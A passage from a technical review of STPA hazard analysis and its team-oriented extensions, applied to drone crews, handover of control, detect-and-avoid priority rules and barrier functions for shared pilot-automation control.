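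The experts also provided information that control diagrams don't contain. One remote pilot estimated that the delay on satellite links caused one in five radio calls to be blocked by another pilot's transmission. An STPA analyst would consider whether a call could arrive late, but would need someone with flying experience to say how often it happens.

Edwards and colleagues excluded the design of the ground control station, so their study could not have found a problem like the levers at Nogales. An STPA team could choose to exclude it too. More fundamentally, a bowtie starts from a hazard that somebody has already named, whereas STPA has analysts examine every command in the diagram, including those that nobody suspects.

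The two studies covered different systems, so comparing their results cannot show which method finds more. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that compared STPA directly with conventional methods. In several, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, plus others, especially in software and system design. But in a study of a collision-avoidance system for cars, STPA found more software errors, while failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each component can fail, found more component failures. The methods complemented each other, which agrees with the Dutch team's experience and is a good reason to use both.

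### No probabilities

McCafferty and Bumgardner explain that STPA deliberately does not estimate how likely a scenario is, because numbers can give a false sense of accuracy. Without likelihood estimates, the team could not dismiss an entry by saying that the operator would never do that, and had to consider when an operator might. The Watchkeeper project team mistakenly dismissed the false touchdown, partly because it thought the weather was unlikely to recur.

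Still, a company that can fix only ten problems this year needs some idea of which matter most. Once STPA has identified how an accident could happen, probabilities can help set those priorities. In the earlier calculation of mismatches and urgent interventions, someone had to think of the common cause first, and then needed the rates to judge how much it mattered.

### Dependence on the analysts

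Elizebeth and colleagues call the method's reliance on the analyst a significant limitation. In their study, a single person sometimes reviewed the results for a whole organization. They used a template of possible causes for each type of unsafe control action, which they say reduced differences between analysts. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, meant to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers check for gaps.

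Such aids can reveal that a team has not considered delayed feedback for a particular command, but not that a command is missing from the control structure or that nobody told the analysts about a rule. An analyst who did not know about the 20-second rule in the farmland example would have no reason to write Scenario 1. An STPA team with the same documents as the Boscombe Down investigators would have struggled with the landing logic just as they did.

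### Long lists and how to rank them

The study by Elizebeth and colleagues shows how quickly the results accumulate. They analysed flights by piloted electric aircraft between London and Silverstone and found 317 unsafe control actions. They wrote scenarios for only the 110 highest-priority actions, which yielded 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. After removing duplicates and ranking the rest, they had 124 high-priority requirements. Existing regulations, policies and procedures did not cover 56 of these, and 27 of the 56 also applied to helicopters already in service. They needed a second method to extract these useful findings from the long list.

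El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA*, describe how the team ranked the entries. They gave each a severity from 1 to 20 and multiplied it by a weight for the controller, from 6 for the regulator to 1 for the aircraft's commander:

Severity-impact score = severity × controller weight

Aviation experts separately scored each entry on criteria such as how critical it was and how hard it would be to detect. A computer randomly varied these scores by up to 10 percent, 1,000 times, to test how stable the ranking was. The final priority came from a grid that combined the experts' ranking with the severity-impact score.

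The controller weight produces odd results. If the commander requests a landing too late while descending towards a busy aerodrome in poor visibility, people could die, and the entry scores 20 × 1 = 20. If the regulator approves a scheduled flight some weeks late, the main harm is to business, but the entry scores 4 × 6 = 24. The experts ranked the commander's error as far more urgent, which partly corrects this. El Badaoui and colleagues defend the weights by arguing that a regulator's decision affects many flights, but acknowledge that one weight for all of a controller's commands may be inaccurate. For unmanned aircraft, the same scheme would probably give the lowest weight to "take manual control", because the supervisor sits just above the aircraft in the hierarchy.

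The random variation does not resolve disagreements between experts either. Two experts put the same pair of entries in opposite orders. On most criteria, they could choose only 1, 2 or 3, so a one-step change alters a score by at least a third. Variations of 10 percent show whether small errors would change the ranking, but not whether using the other expert's scores would.

El Badaoui and colleagues intend the ranking to decide which entries come first, not to discard the others. But analysts rank the entries before they write the scenarios, and some mismatches over authority look serious only after someone has written the scenario. An analyst ranking commands by severity would have put the iris lever on the camera console at Nogales near the bottom, unless a scenario had already shown what the lever would do when control of the aircraft moved to that console.

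## Analysing teams in which authority is shared or moves

Ordinary STPA examines one controller's commands at a time, so it can miss a hazard that arises only when two controllers' commands combine. Suppose the power-line aircraft is flying up the valley towards rising ground, and both Ines and Tomas can command it from their stations. Ines orders it to climb to 300 metres. A second later Tomas, who has seen the same slope, orders a steep turn back down the valley. Either command alone would have kept the aircraft safe, but together they make it stall, which means its wings no longer produce enough lift to hold it up.

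With its wings level, this aircraft stalls below 7 metres a second. In a turn at 60 degrees of bank the wings have to produce twice as much lift, and lift grows with the square of speed, so:

Stalling speed in the turn = 7 × √2 ≈ 9.9 metres a second

The aircraft cruises at 12 metres a second, which is fast enough for the turn, but the climb slows it to 9, which is enough only with the wings level.

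An analyst reviewing each person's commands would record that it is unsafe for Ines not to climb when the ground is rising, and unsafe for Tomas not to turn. Both entries are correct, but the aircraft would crash if the crew both climbed and turned.

Ordinary STPA can express the missing hazard. An analyst who knew the aircraft well might think to write that Tomas orders a steep turn when the aircraft is already climbing. But the context of a command can include almost anything, and STPA does not direct the analyst to the other person's commands. Two extensions of STPA do, both from doctoral theses that Nancy Leveson supervised at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

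### STPA-Coordination

The older extension, STPA-Coordination, comes from Kip Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017). (A different Johnson led the analysis of one operator with several aircraft.) Kip Johnson argues that when the decisions of several people or programs depend on one another, safety comes partly from how well they coordinate. STPA-Coordination therefore adds steps in which analysts look for ways that poor coordination could lead to an unsafe command. As a guide, they use four cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements, which include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

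Each of these four elements raises a different question about the climb and the turn. Are both stations allowed to order the aircraft away from terrain? Can Tomas hear what Ines has decided before he acts? Could he have predicted that she would choose a climb? Do they both know that the aircraft cannot climb and turn steeply at once? They might not both know this even if they had been talking all morning.

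The slides *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) state that "Coordination ≠ communication". Ines and Tomas could coordinate without communicating if they both knew a rule that only the station nearer the hazard may act.

Kip Johnson applied STPA-Coordination to the integration of unmanned aircraft into military and civil flight operations, and compared the results with the official functional hazard analysis, a conventional assessment of what happens when each function of a system fails. STPA-Coordination gave additional insights into hazardous coordination and how to address it. A companion method for investigating accidents, applied to a 2003 case in which a Patriot missile battery fired on its own side in the Iraq war, also yielded influences and recommendations that were not in the official reports.

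In both comparisons, the person who designed the method also applied it and judged the outcome. Hindsight also weakens the Patriot comparison, because everyone already knew what had gone wrong. Still, an assessment organized by function has no obvious place for harm caused by two functions that each work correctly, so a method built around coordination could plausibly find problems that such an assessment had missed.

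*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to teams of people and autonomous machines. The work grew out of Pennington's thesis, *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (2024), about a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany a crewed fighter. Such a wingman is harder to analyse than a drone on a stored route, because its software makes decisions that the pilot's decisions depend on, and the pilot has another aircraft to fly.

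Entering the loyal wingman analysis into a systems-modelling program took 54 hours, according to the 2024 slides. Pennington and colleagues noticed a possible learning effect in the early steps, while the later steps required more creativity and more knowledge of the system. Software can keep the entries linked and consistent, but analysts spend their time on the work that needs this creativity and knowledge, which the software cannot do.

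Others at the Air Force Institute of Technology have since used the method. Matarazzo applied it to an autonomous space system and derived 139 design constraints from a single vertical relationship, between a higher and a lower controller. Shea matched the method's outputs to the safety tasks in MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, and surveyed experts about using the resulting model to communicate safety information. This shows that engineers can fit the method into a military programme, but not whether it finds the most important hazards.

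### The nine dynamics of STPA-Teaming

Kopeikin (2024) developed the second extension, STPA-Teaming, in *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*. STPA-Coordination prompts analysts with things that coordination depends on, whereas STPA-Teaming starts from nine kinds of interaction that occur when controllers work together. Kopeikin calls these collaborative dynamics, and all nine could occur during one afternoon of the power-line crew's work.

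| Dynamic | How it might look in the power-line crew |
|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Ines and Tomas settle between them who photographs which pylon, and neither gives the other orders |
| Mutually closing control loops | Ines steers while Tomas, who can see the aircraft, tells her how near it is to the wires |
| Cognitive alignment | Both have the same understanding of who is flying and which pylon comes next |
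| Shared authority | Either station can order a climb |
| Transfer of authority | Ines passes manual control to Tomas |
| Dynamic authority | What Tomas is allowed to command changes as the flight goes on |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Ines directs Tomas in the south of the valley, and he directs her in the north |
| Dynamic membership | A third station, or a second aircraft, joins the flight |
| Dynamic connectivity | A ridge cuts the radio between the two stations for part of the flight |

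Cognitive alignment differs from the others because it concerns what the controllers believe, and most of the others can disturb it. For example, a transfer of authority changes a fact that both controllers need to know, and a ridge between the stations can stop one of them from learning of the change.

Kopeikin and colleagues extend the control structure to include the dynamics. In their general diagram, each controller has a model of the aircraft or other process, as in ordinary STPA, and also a model of its collaborators. The diagram shows whether controllers exchange messages or only observe each other, and it includes their capacity, since a controller with authority may be too busy to use it.

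They describe the surrounding team along seven dimensions: whether the controllers are people or machines, whether they are peers or one supervises another, how widely they are connected, how they exchange information, whether their roles are fixed in advance, whether they share the same aims, and whether their designers developed them together or they first meet in the field. Ines and Tomas are cooperative peers with prescribed roles. Two companies' drones that meet over a town may have no common designer and no communication channel. Each must then predict what the other will do from its movements or without any information.

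One example is ACAS X, an airborne collision-avoidance system. The units on two aircraft coordinate with each other, with the flight crews above them in the hierarchy and air traffic controllers above the crews. An analyst who examined only the link between the two units would miss the kind of conflict that led to the 2002 collision over Germany.

### Sixteen combinations of two commands

An unsafe combination of control actions is a set of commands, given or withheld by several controllers, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Ines can give or withhold the climb, and give or withhold the turn. Tomas has the same choices. That makes four yes-or-no choices, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. When the aircraft is flying towards the slope, they turn out like this:

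| | Tomas gives neither | Tomas orders the climb | Tomas orders the turn | Tomas orders both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines gives neither | Hits the slope | Safe | Safe | Stalls |
| Ines orders the climb | Safe | Safe | Stalls | Stalls |
| Ines orders the turn | Safe | Stalls | Safe | Stalls |
| Ines orders both | Stalls | Stalls | Stalls | Stalls |

Two climb orders are harmless here because each specifies a target height. If the command were "climb by 50 metres", the second order would add to the first, and the analyst would have to look at that cell again.

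Ten of the 16 combinations are unsafe, and nine of those end in a stall. In seven of the nine, one person orders both the climb and the turn, which an analyst could find by studying that person alone. In the other two, one person orders the climb and the other orders the turn, and neither command would be unsafe without the other. The tenth unsafe combination is the top left cell, where withholding both commands is unsafe for Ines only if Tomas withholds them too.

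The grid covers commands given and withheld. For a team, Kopeikin and colleagues replace ordinary STPA's entries for timing and duration with the order in which two controllers start and end their commands. They list eight orderings for two controllers and two commands. Each ordering puts the start or end of one command before the start or end of the other, and either command's event can come first, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

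Whether two commands are safe can depend on their order. The aircraft stalls if Tomas starts the turn before Ines ends the climb, but the turn is safe if she ends the climb first and the aircraft has time to regain speed. The context has to include that time condition, because the order alone does not show whether the turn starts half a second or half a minute after the climb ends.

The same orderings show whether the handover of a single command has an authority gap, in which Ines stops steering before Tomas starts, or an overlap, in which he starts before she stops.

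### How abstraction limits the growth

With n controllers and m commands, there are 2ⁿᵐ give-or-withhold combinations. If the autopilot can also climb and turn by itself, the 16 combinations become 64. Four controllers with five commands each would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, which is too many to examine one by one.

Kopeikin manages this growth with an algorithm that automates part of the search and uses abstraction, which means treating several combinations as one until the difference between them matters. In the grid, for example, the analyst can start by ignoring who gives each command. That leaves four cases, in which the team gives neither command, only the climb, only the turn, or both. The analyst marks "neither" and "both" as unsafe and splits only those two into their detailed versions, one for "neither" and nine for "both". The other six cells are safe and need no further work.

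This saves little in a grid of 16, but with five commands there are only 32 cases at the level of the whole team, regardless of how many controllers it has.

The grouping is safe only if it makes no difference who gives a command. Suppose Ines's station measures height from its own site, which is 80 metres lower than Tomas's. Her order to climb to 300 metres would then leave the aircraft 80 metres lower than the same order from him, perhaps too low to clear the slope. An analyst who had marked "the team orders a climb" as safe would not split that case and so would miss the difference. An algorithm can reliably list every combination, but a person still has to judge each group, and wrongly marking a group as safe excludes every combination in it from further analysis.

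### A gap: neither station acts

The first entry to explain, in the top left cell, is that neither Ines nor Tomas orders a climb or a turn when the aircraft is flying towards rising ground.

Kopeikin and colleagues look for causes in four steps. The analyst first reasons about how control could work inside the team, then looks for causes within each controller, then for causes that arise from collaboration between controllers, and finally adds the causes that ordinary STPA covers, such as a dropped radio command.

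The flight plan gives Tomas the northern half of the line, so control could depend either on where the aircraft is or on what he and Ines tell each other. Ines assumes that he takes over at the halfway pylon, while Tomas waits for her to call. Once the aircraft passes the pylon, each has a wrong model of the other, although both have correct models of the aircraft and the slope. This is the "each defers" cell of the earlier four-cell table, with two people in place of a person and a program.

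The way the two people work together helps to explain why nobody corrects the error. Two events could trigger the transfer of authority, and there is no rule for choosing between them. Nothing checks whether the two people agree about who is flying, so their agreement depends on a chance remark. Ines does remark that the aircraft is "coming up to halfway", but the ridge between the stations blocks the radio.

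The transfer must therefore have a single trigger, and Ines must keep control until it occurs. If the trigger is Tomas's spoken acceptance, Ines keeps flying if the radio is blocked, which closes this gap. This may open another gap, because the aircraft is now moving out of range of her station. The analyst would have to return to the grid and include "Ines's commands do not arrive" in the context.

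### An overlap: both stations act

The second entry is that Ines orders the climb and Tomas orders the turn when the aircraft is flying towards rising ground.

This time the team's control works as intended, because both stations have authority to avoid terrain and whoever sees the danger first is supposed to act. Neither person has misread the slope. Tomas's model of Ines is two seconds out of date because her command takes that long to show on his screen, and he presses his button after one second. The team-level cause is that they share authority and neither has priority. Lateral coordination by voice would solve the problem if speaking were quicker than pressing a button.

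The analyst could require the autopilot to reject a second avoidance command until it has completed the first. That would prevent the stall, but if Ines's climb led towards a cable that only Tomas could see, the autopilot would also reject the turn that could save the aircraft. It might be better to require the autopilot to check whether it can carry out both commands safely and, if it cannot, to choose one and tell both stations which it chose. The autopilot would then be making the decision, so the analyst should add it as a third controller and examine the 64 combinations.

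A thoughtful analyst could have found the causes in both examples with ordinary STPA. STPA-Teaming adds a reason to examine every cell, including those where each person has behaved well.

### A survey of 101 interactions

To see how many real systems have such dynamics, Kopeikin and colleagues used the seven dimensions and nine dynamics to classify 101 interactions between controllers in aerospace systems described in the literature. The systems included drone light shows, formation flying, automatic ground-collision avoidance, swarms, and a ground station that assists an airliner's single pilot. They separated interactions between people from those involving machines, and systems in use from systems still being planned.

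They conclude that designers are building these dynamics into systems and that, within the sample, planned systems had more complex interactions than those already in service. They state that the analysis does not represent all systems. The comparison of structure was also mixed, as the planned machines resembled human teams more than existing machines do in some respects and less in others.

The 101 examples are enough to support the first conclusion. The second could have more than one explanation. Aerospace teams may be moving towards more complicated machines, or designers may propose elaborate interactions and remove them before anything flies. The sample cannot show which explanation is right, because it compares different systems at one time rather than following each from proposal to service. In either case, the authority problems in planned systems deserve attention, because a division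 of authority is easiest to change during planning.

### A crewed and uncrewed team, analysed twice

The main test of STPA-Teaming is a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. Kopeikin reports that the method found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had not.

Either of two earlier analyses from the same MIT group could be the one in question, but neither link is confirmed. Robertson (2019), in *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, applied ordinary STPA to an unmanned wingman for fighter pilots, which matches the subject of the case study. The other candidate is the 2021 study by Johnson and colleagues, including Kopeikin. Kopeikin and colleagues use an example from that study, in which an operator approves a plan too late, to introduce ordinary STPA before extending it. Both studies used ordinary STPA,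 so whichever was the baseline, the comparison is between the extended method and the ordinary one.

The new findings were causes related to the collaborative dynamics. A hypothetical example shows how the earlier approach could miss such a cause. Suppose that, in Johnson and colleagues' system, a nearby helicopter pilot can also redirect any of the operator's aircraft. While the operator is checking a plan that needs three drones, the pilot sends one of them to look behind a hill. The operator approves the plan on time, and the pilot's command was also reasonable, but the plan now relies on a drone that has left. An analyst examining the approval as a single command would find the problem only if they had thought to include the pilot in its context.

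A second analysis was likely to find something new, because the later analysts had more time in total and people from the same group had already worked on this kind of system. The reported result also covers only what the second analysis added. To judge the extension, one would need to know whether it missed anything the earlier analysis had found, and how many of the new causes would change the design. A fairer test would give two teams the same system, documents and number of hours, and let only one team use STPA-Teaming. The engine-control case, in which the analysts' predictions came true, is stronger evidence for ordinary STPA than this comparison is for the extension.

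### Drone operators in Norway

Observing real crews can at least show whether people run into the problems these methods describe. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, studied operators on a certification course for Valkyrie, a system of cooperating drones at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The five-day course included a day and a half in the classroom, a day in a simulator and two and a half days of live flying. Operators managed up to three drones.

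The crew members alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks and watched what the drones found, while the vehicle operator handled launch, landing and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and the crews' own reviews. They then applied STPA-Coordination, concentrating on two sessions held on 1 February 2024, before the examination. Strong gusts interrupted one session, and the crew completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud.

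Operators sometimes misjudged whether a message was a command or advice from a peer, particularly when they were switching roles. This delayed tasks and left them with different expectations. For example, "Drone 2 low battery", which Stensrud and colleagues give as a typical message, could be information for the mission operator to weigh or a request to release the drone at once. Someone who held the other role ten minutes earlier may still interpret it as they would have in that role. The confusion arose even though the operators had followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines in both sessions.

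The system announced each "new detection", and when several drones were in the air, these alerts sometimes overwhelmed the operators, who missed cues or responded late.

A supervisor can be unable to plan around a fallback even when it works reliably. The drones' fallback behaviour was reliable when the link failed or a battery ran critically low, but the operators were unsure which sensor the software would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task. The team watching the Ressac helicopter had the same difficulty.

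The two sessions are enough to show that trained, compliant operators can confuse a command with advice, since one clear case would do that, but they are far too few to show how often it happens. If the confusion appeared in both sessions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of sessions affected would run from 16 to 100 percent. If it appeared in only one, the interval would run from about 1 to 99 percent. These ranges also assume that the sessions were independent, although they took place on the same day, on the same course and with the same equipment.

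The favourable finding about the fallback is even weaker as a general result. A fallback that went wrong in one session out of ten would still get through two sessions without trouble 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

Stensrud and colleagues report coordination breakdowns in all nine elements. That result is partly a product of the checklist, as with the human-factors classification applied to the Nogales crash. They also conclude that their constraints and training directly improved operators' understanding of who had authority, but they describe both as proposals and give no before-and-after measurements.

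One proposal is an interface that shows which role has command authority. The establishment could test it on later courses by giving it to half the crews, then counting in the voice logs how often someone treats a command as advice or advice as a command.

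## Design measures that keep control clear

If each station keeps its own record of the last handover, those records can differ on who holds control. It is safer to keep a single record on the aircraft, which has to accept or reject each command anyway, and to display that record at every station.

### One record of who holds control

The newer MAVLink handover messages provide such a record, though MAVLink's *Dialect* lists them as drafts not yet meant for production use. One component on the aircraft keeps the record and broadcasts it about once a second and whenever it changes. The other components copy it. An entry of 0 means that no station holds control, so crew members can see this instead of each assuming that someone else has control.

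The record of who holds control can go out of date, because every screen keeps showing the last reported holder if the link fails. A station should therefore grey out the entry when it is too old. If the aircraft reports once a second and the link drops one report in ten at random, a station that greys out the entry after three missed reports will do so about three times an hour (3,600 × 0.9 × 0.1³ ≈ 3.2), and operators may learn to ignore it. Waiting for five missed reports reduces this to about once in 31 hours, but the screen may then show the wrong holder for two seconds longer.

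The operator must also be ready to receive control. *Add support for multi-GCS operation* (Davidsastresas, 2025) requires an operator who asks for control to click again within 10 seconds after the current holder agrees. Davidsastresas explains that the operator does not know when the agreement will come and might otherwise receive the aircraft while looking elsewhere.

The display software can itself introduce errors. In the 2026 update, Davidsastresas fixed a countdown that could keep running after a request had ended, and that restarted from an old value when an operator reopened the panel. The update blocks joystick movements from other stations, but not when nobody holds control, so two operators could both steer an unclaimed aircraft unless the autopilot prevents it.

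The record of who holds control may also need a separate entry for each power instead of a single name. In *development.xml*, ArduPilot developer peterbarker doubts that the draft messages are fit for purpose and argues that only one station at a time should be able to stream position commands. Other powers, such as moving the camera, could be safe to share.

### The mode in force

On the power-line flight, the supervisor believed the aircraft was already in the mode she had requested. Her station could have prevented this by showing "route requested" until the aircraft reported that it was flying the route, and sounding a tone if no such report came within three seconds. The aircraft's heartbeat message already includes its mode, so this needs no new message.

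An acknowledgement of the supervisor's command is weaker evidence of the aircraft's current mode than a new report of that mode. The aircraft could accept the command and then leave the requested mode a second later because of a low battery. The control station should therefore keep comparing the mode the supervisor last requested with the mode in each new report.

She may press the button again when she hears the tone. That is harmless if each mode has its own button. But if one button toggles between manual and route, and the first press worked but the report was late, her second press will undo the first.

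The position of the warning matters too. In a study by Dehais and colleagues, nine of thirteen participants missed a mode change on the screen while they watched the video. A mode label inside the video would be closer to where they were looking, though it might cover something they needed to see.

### Blocking a transfer until the controls match

In the handover from Ines to Tomas, an interlock would block the transfer until Tomas moved his throttle from closed to within, say, five points of the 60 percent at which Ines is flying. The interlock should compare his lever with the setting the aircraft is carrying out rather than with Ines's lever, because the aircraft can still report its throttle setting if her console freezes, as the one at Nogales did.

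A crew in a hurry may also need to override the block, for instance because a lever has jammed. The override should leave the aircraft's throttle and fuel settings as they are until the new pilot deliberately changes them. For example, the aircraft could ignore Tomas's throttle until he moves it through 60 percent, and then follow it normally. But if he needs less power at once and pulls back a lever that is already closed, nothing will happen. He could easily conclude that he does not have control, so his screen must show which controls are not yet active.

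The transfer screen should also show Tomas the autopilot's next automatic action, such as a climb, and ask him to confirm it.

### Rechecking a plan after approval

The operator approved the 2:20 valley crossing before the rescue helicopter arrived. The software could have stored the conditions behind that approval, such as no other traffic in the valley between 2:15 and 2:25, wind below 10 metres a second, and enough battery to return. It could then have rechecked them until the aircraft finished crossing and, if one failed, sent an alert naming it.

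Too many alerts would cause the same overload that Johnson and colleagues found with constant replanning. If the wind keeps moving between 9.9 and 10.1, a simple limit of 10 produces an alert each time the wind rises past it. The software can avoid this by raising the alert at 10 and clearing it only below 8.

Designers must also choose what the aircraft does while it waits for an answer. A supervisor with ten drones may take 108 seconds to look at this one, so an aircraft that continues by default could enter the valley before she reads the alert. Holding outside the valley would be safer here, but it uses battery power and may put the aircraft in someone else's way.

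The recheck covers only the conditions that somebody listed. If the software has no information about cranes, it will not flag a route that runs through one, and the absence of an alert may make the operator more confident in the plan.

### Rehearsing what the software will do

A crew can check what an aircraft will do by rehearsing its commands before take-off. At Ballina, the pilot could have selected "home" in a rehearsal mode with the rotors stopped, and the station would have drawn a 1,200-kilometre route using the coordinates stored on board.

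A rehearsal has to use the aircraft's actual software and the settings for that flight. In a simulator built from Watchkeeper's manuals, the aircraft would have landed normally in fog, because the manuals did not describe how cloud could cause a false touchdown. The air traffic controllers in Albuquerque had learned a route from real lost-link flights, but the crew had since changed it. Crews should therefore repeat the rehearsal whenever they change the route, the home position or the software.

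The rehearsal can itself create a mismatch. If a technician shortens the lost-link timer to save time in a test and forgets to restore it, the aircraft will turn for home earlier than the crew expects. The station should compare the stored settings before and after each rehearsal and block the launch if they differ.

### Whose command takes effect

These measures help people and software agree, but the two can still give conflicting commands, so a rule must determine which command takes effect. The rule matters most when another aircraft is close, because there may be no time to discuss which command to follow.

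Under human priority, the aircraft follows the pilot whenever a command arrives. This protects against faulty avoidance software because the pilot can reject a turn that makes no sense. But a remote pilot sees delayed information, and the pilot's command takes time to reach the aircraft. If the round trip takes two seconds, two aircraft closing at 100 metres a second will be 200 metres closer before even an immediate response takes effect.

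Giving the machine priority removes the delay. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) tests this in a simulated dive from 3,500 metres, in which the pilot keeps pushing the nose down and rolling. The system keeps the aircraft above a minimum height but still lets the pilot's commands influence the flight where that is safe, so its priority is limited to preventing the aircraft from hitting the ground. However, this rule depends on the software having accurate information, and a system with the wrong height could take control from a pilot who knows the correct one.

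A third possibility is to let the time left decide. In an invented encounter, the aircraft will come closest to another in 30 seconds. The avoiding turn takes 12 seconds, the pilot needs 10 to decide, and the link adds 2 for the round trip:

Time needed = 12 + 10 + 2 = 24 seconds

The software has 6 seconds to spare, so it can wait for the pilot for now. If the link delay were 10 seconds, the total would be 32 seconds, and the software would have to act at once. This rule gives the pilot control where it is useful, but it also makes priority depend on a link delay that the pilot may not notice. The station should therefore show the pilot a countdown to when the software will act.

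The display may also affect how long the pilot needs. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compared guidance that marks bands to avoid with guidance that proposes a route. Among the remote pilots, 89 percent preferred the proposed route and one had no preference, which is consistent with eight of nine. They also rated the route guidance higher for competence and trust. These are opinions from a small group, and a pilot who trusts a proposed route may check it less.

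The rule must also cover the end of the encounter. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023), from Boeing's research division, notes that the standards specify the avoiding manoeuvre but not what happens once the aircraft are clear of each other. If the pilot expects the software to rejoin the route, but the software holds its new heading until the pilot gives a command, nobody is directing the aircraft.

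### Waiting for a delayed pilot

Tabassum and Bai developed a rule for drones with slow links, based on the time left. They model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each choice leads to several possible next states with known probabilities. The state consists of the distance between the aircraft in two horizontal directions, their difference in height, their relative vertical speed, and the intruder's speed and heading. Each second, the software can wait for the pilot or start an avoidance manoeuvre.

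Avoiding scores 0. The score for waiting depends on the predicted horizontal miss distance and the height difference, both in metres:

Score = 1 − the smaller of (1,220 ÷ miss distance) and (122 ÷ height difference)

If the aircraft will miss by 2,440 metres and differ in height by 61 metres, the two ratios are 0.5 and 2. The score is 0.5, which favours waiting. If the miss distance is 610 metres instead, both ratios are 2 and the score is −1, which favours avoiding. The software also includes the expected scores of later seconds, giving less weight to those further ahead.

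Tabassum and Bai used the solution to map how long the drone can wait in each state. The times ranged from 1 to 40 seconds, and most were between 5 and 10. In flight, the drone waits only if the map allows at least four seconds and the software predicts no loss of safe separation within a set time ahead. If a late command is still safe, the drone carries it out. Otherwise it looks for a safe manoeuvre in the direction the pilot chose, then for one in the same plane (horizontal or vertical), then for any safe manoeuvre.

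They compared this with a system that gave control to the avoidance software whenever no command was available. With a link delay that varied around an average of about five seconds, these transfers fell from 87,153 to 10,278. The number of commands that arrived but were overridden by the software fell from 7,564 to zero.

That zero depends on what counts as an override. The new system received 921,993 commands and altered 68,019 of them, about 7 percent. On average across the test groups, 84 percent of the altered commands kept the pilot's direction. The rest kept only the plane of motion, so a pilot who ordered a left turn could see the aircraft turn right. Unless the station displays the reason for the change, the pilot may think the command was lost or someone else is flying.

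There were no near mid-air collisions, but the other safety results are less clear. Tabassum and Bai state the new system had the fewest encounters with a loss of safe separation, but their risk figure for it is 19 percent higher (2.81 against 2.36 in ten million). Both can be true if the losses were fewer but lasted longer. None of the losses was severe by their measure.

They describe these risks as "remote" on an FAA scale of events per flight hour. But they calculate each risk by dividing the share of simulated time spent too close by the total number of simulated hours. Running twice as many similar encounters would halve the result without making any flight safer. These figures can be used to compare the two systems, but not to place either on the FAA's scale.

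The simulations also replaced the pilot with a computer model that chose manoeuvres using an avoidance program. They therefore could not test whether a human pilot would be confused by a turn he or she had not ordered, which is the main risk of altering commands. No trial of the method with real pilots appears to have followed.

### When the limits follow the fault

Some systems blend control by continuously adding the automation's command to the pilot's, so they need a rule for how much the automation may contribute. Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, identify a weakness in rules that use measurements from the assisted flight. Faulty assistance changes those measurements, which can lead the rule to allow more faulty assistance.

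Suppose a rule keeps the pilot's workload within 20 points of its recent level. Without assistance the level is 100, so the limits are 80 and 120. A fault pushes the workload to 115, which is allowed, and the limits move to 95 and 135. The fault then pushes it to 130, which is also allowed. The workload can keep rising in this way without breaking the rule.

To remedy this, Uzun and Yildiz take the limits from a simulation that runs alongside the real flight. The simulation contains the same aircraft and a model of the pilot, but no assistance. In the example, the limits would stay at 80 and 120 whatever the fault did.

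They enforce the limits with barrier functions. A barrier function is a number that is positive inside a limit and zero at the limit. For each workload limit in their tests, the software requires that:

Rate of change ≥ −5 × barrier value

When the value is 10, it may fall by at most 50 a second. At 1 it may fall by at most 5 a second, and at 0 it may not fall at all, so it can approach the limit but not cross it. Every barrier has a condition of this form, and the software changes the automation's assistance only as much as needed to satisfy them all before passing it on.

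Two barriers keep the workload between its upper and lower limits. Workload is defined as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. A third barrier, with a factor of 10 instead of 5, stops the real flight from moving too far from the simulated one. The size of that permitted gap determines how much the workload trends in the two flights can differ, and the limits are widened to allow for this difference. As a result, switching the assistance off always satisfies all three barriers.

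They tested the method in a simulation of an F-16 fighter whose pilot was trying to follow a changing pitch angle. The assistance began after 10 seconds, either working properly or with one of four faults. The table shows how much the tracking error changed compared with the pilot flying alone.

| Assistance | Without the barriers | With the barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
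| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The barriers greatly reduced the harm from each fault but also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that worked. Uzun and Yildiz compared this method with their earlier one only for the drifting fault. The earlier method's limits followed the real flight, and in that test they moved with the fault.

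The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The equations for the aircraft and the pilot are linear and correct, and the pilot can keep the aircraft stable without assistance.
- The software has the full state of the aircraft and the pilot model, and the path the pilot is trying to follow.
- The real and simulated flights start in the same state, and all the barriers are satisfied at that moment.
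- The automation's command affects the pitch angle only through the aircraft's motion, not instantly.
- The command the software calculates takes effect as intended.

The equations also omit wind and link delay. A gust would move the real aircraft but not the simulated one, so the third barrier could restrict assistance that was working well. A pilot startled by a fault may also stop behaving like the model.

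Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee covers workload and the gap between the two flights, but not collisions. A supervised drone poses a harder problem, because switching off the automation may leave nobody flying it. A design for such a drone would need a different baseline, perhaps a simple, separately tested autopilot.

### Explanations that people believe

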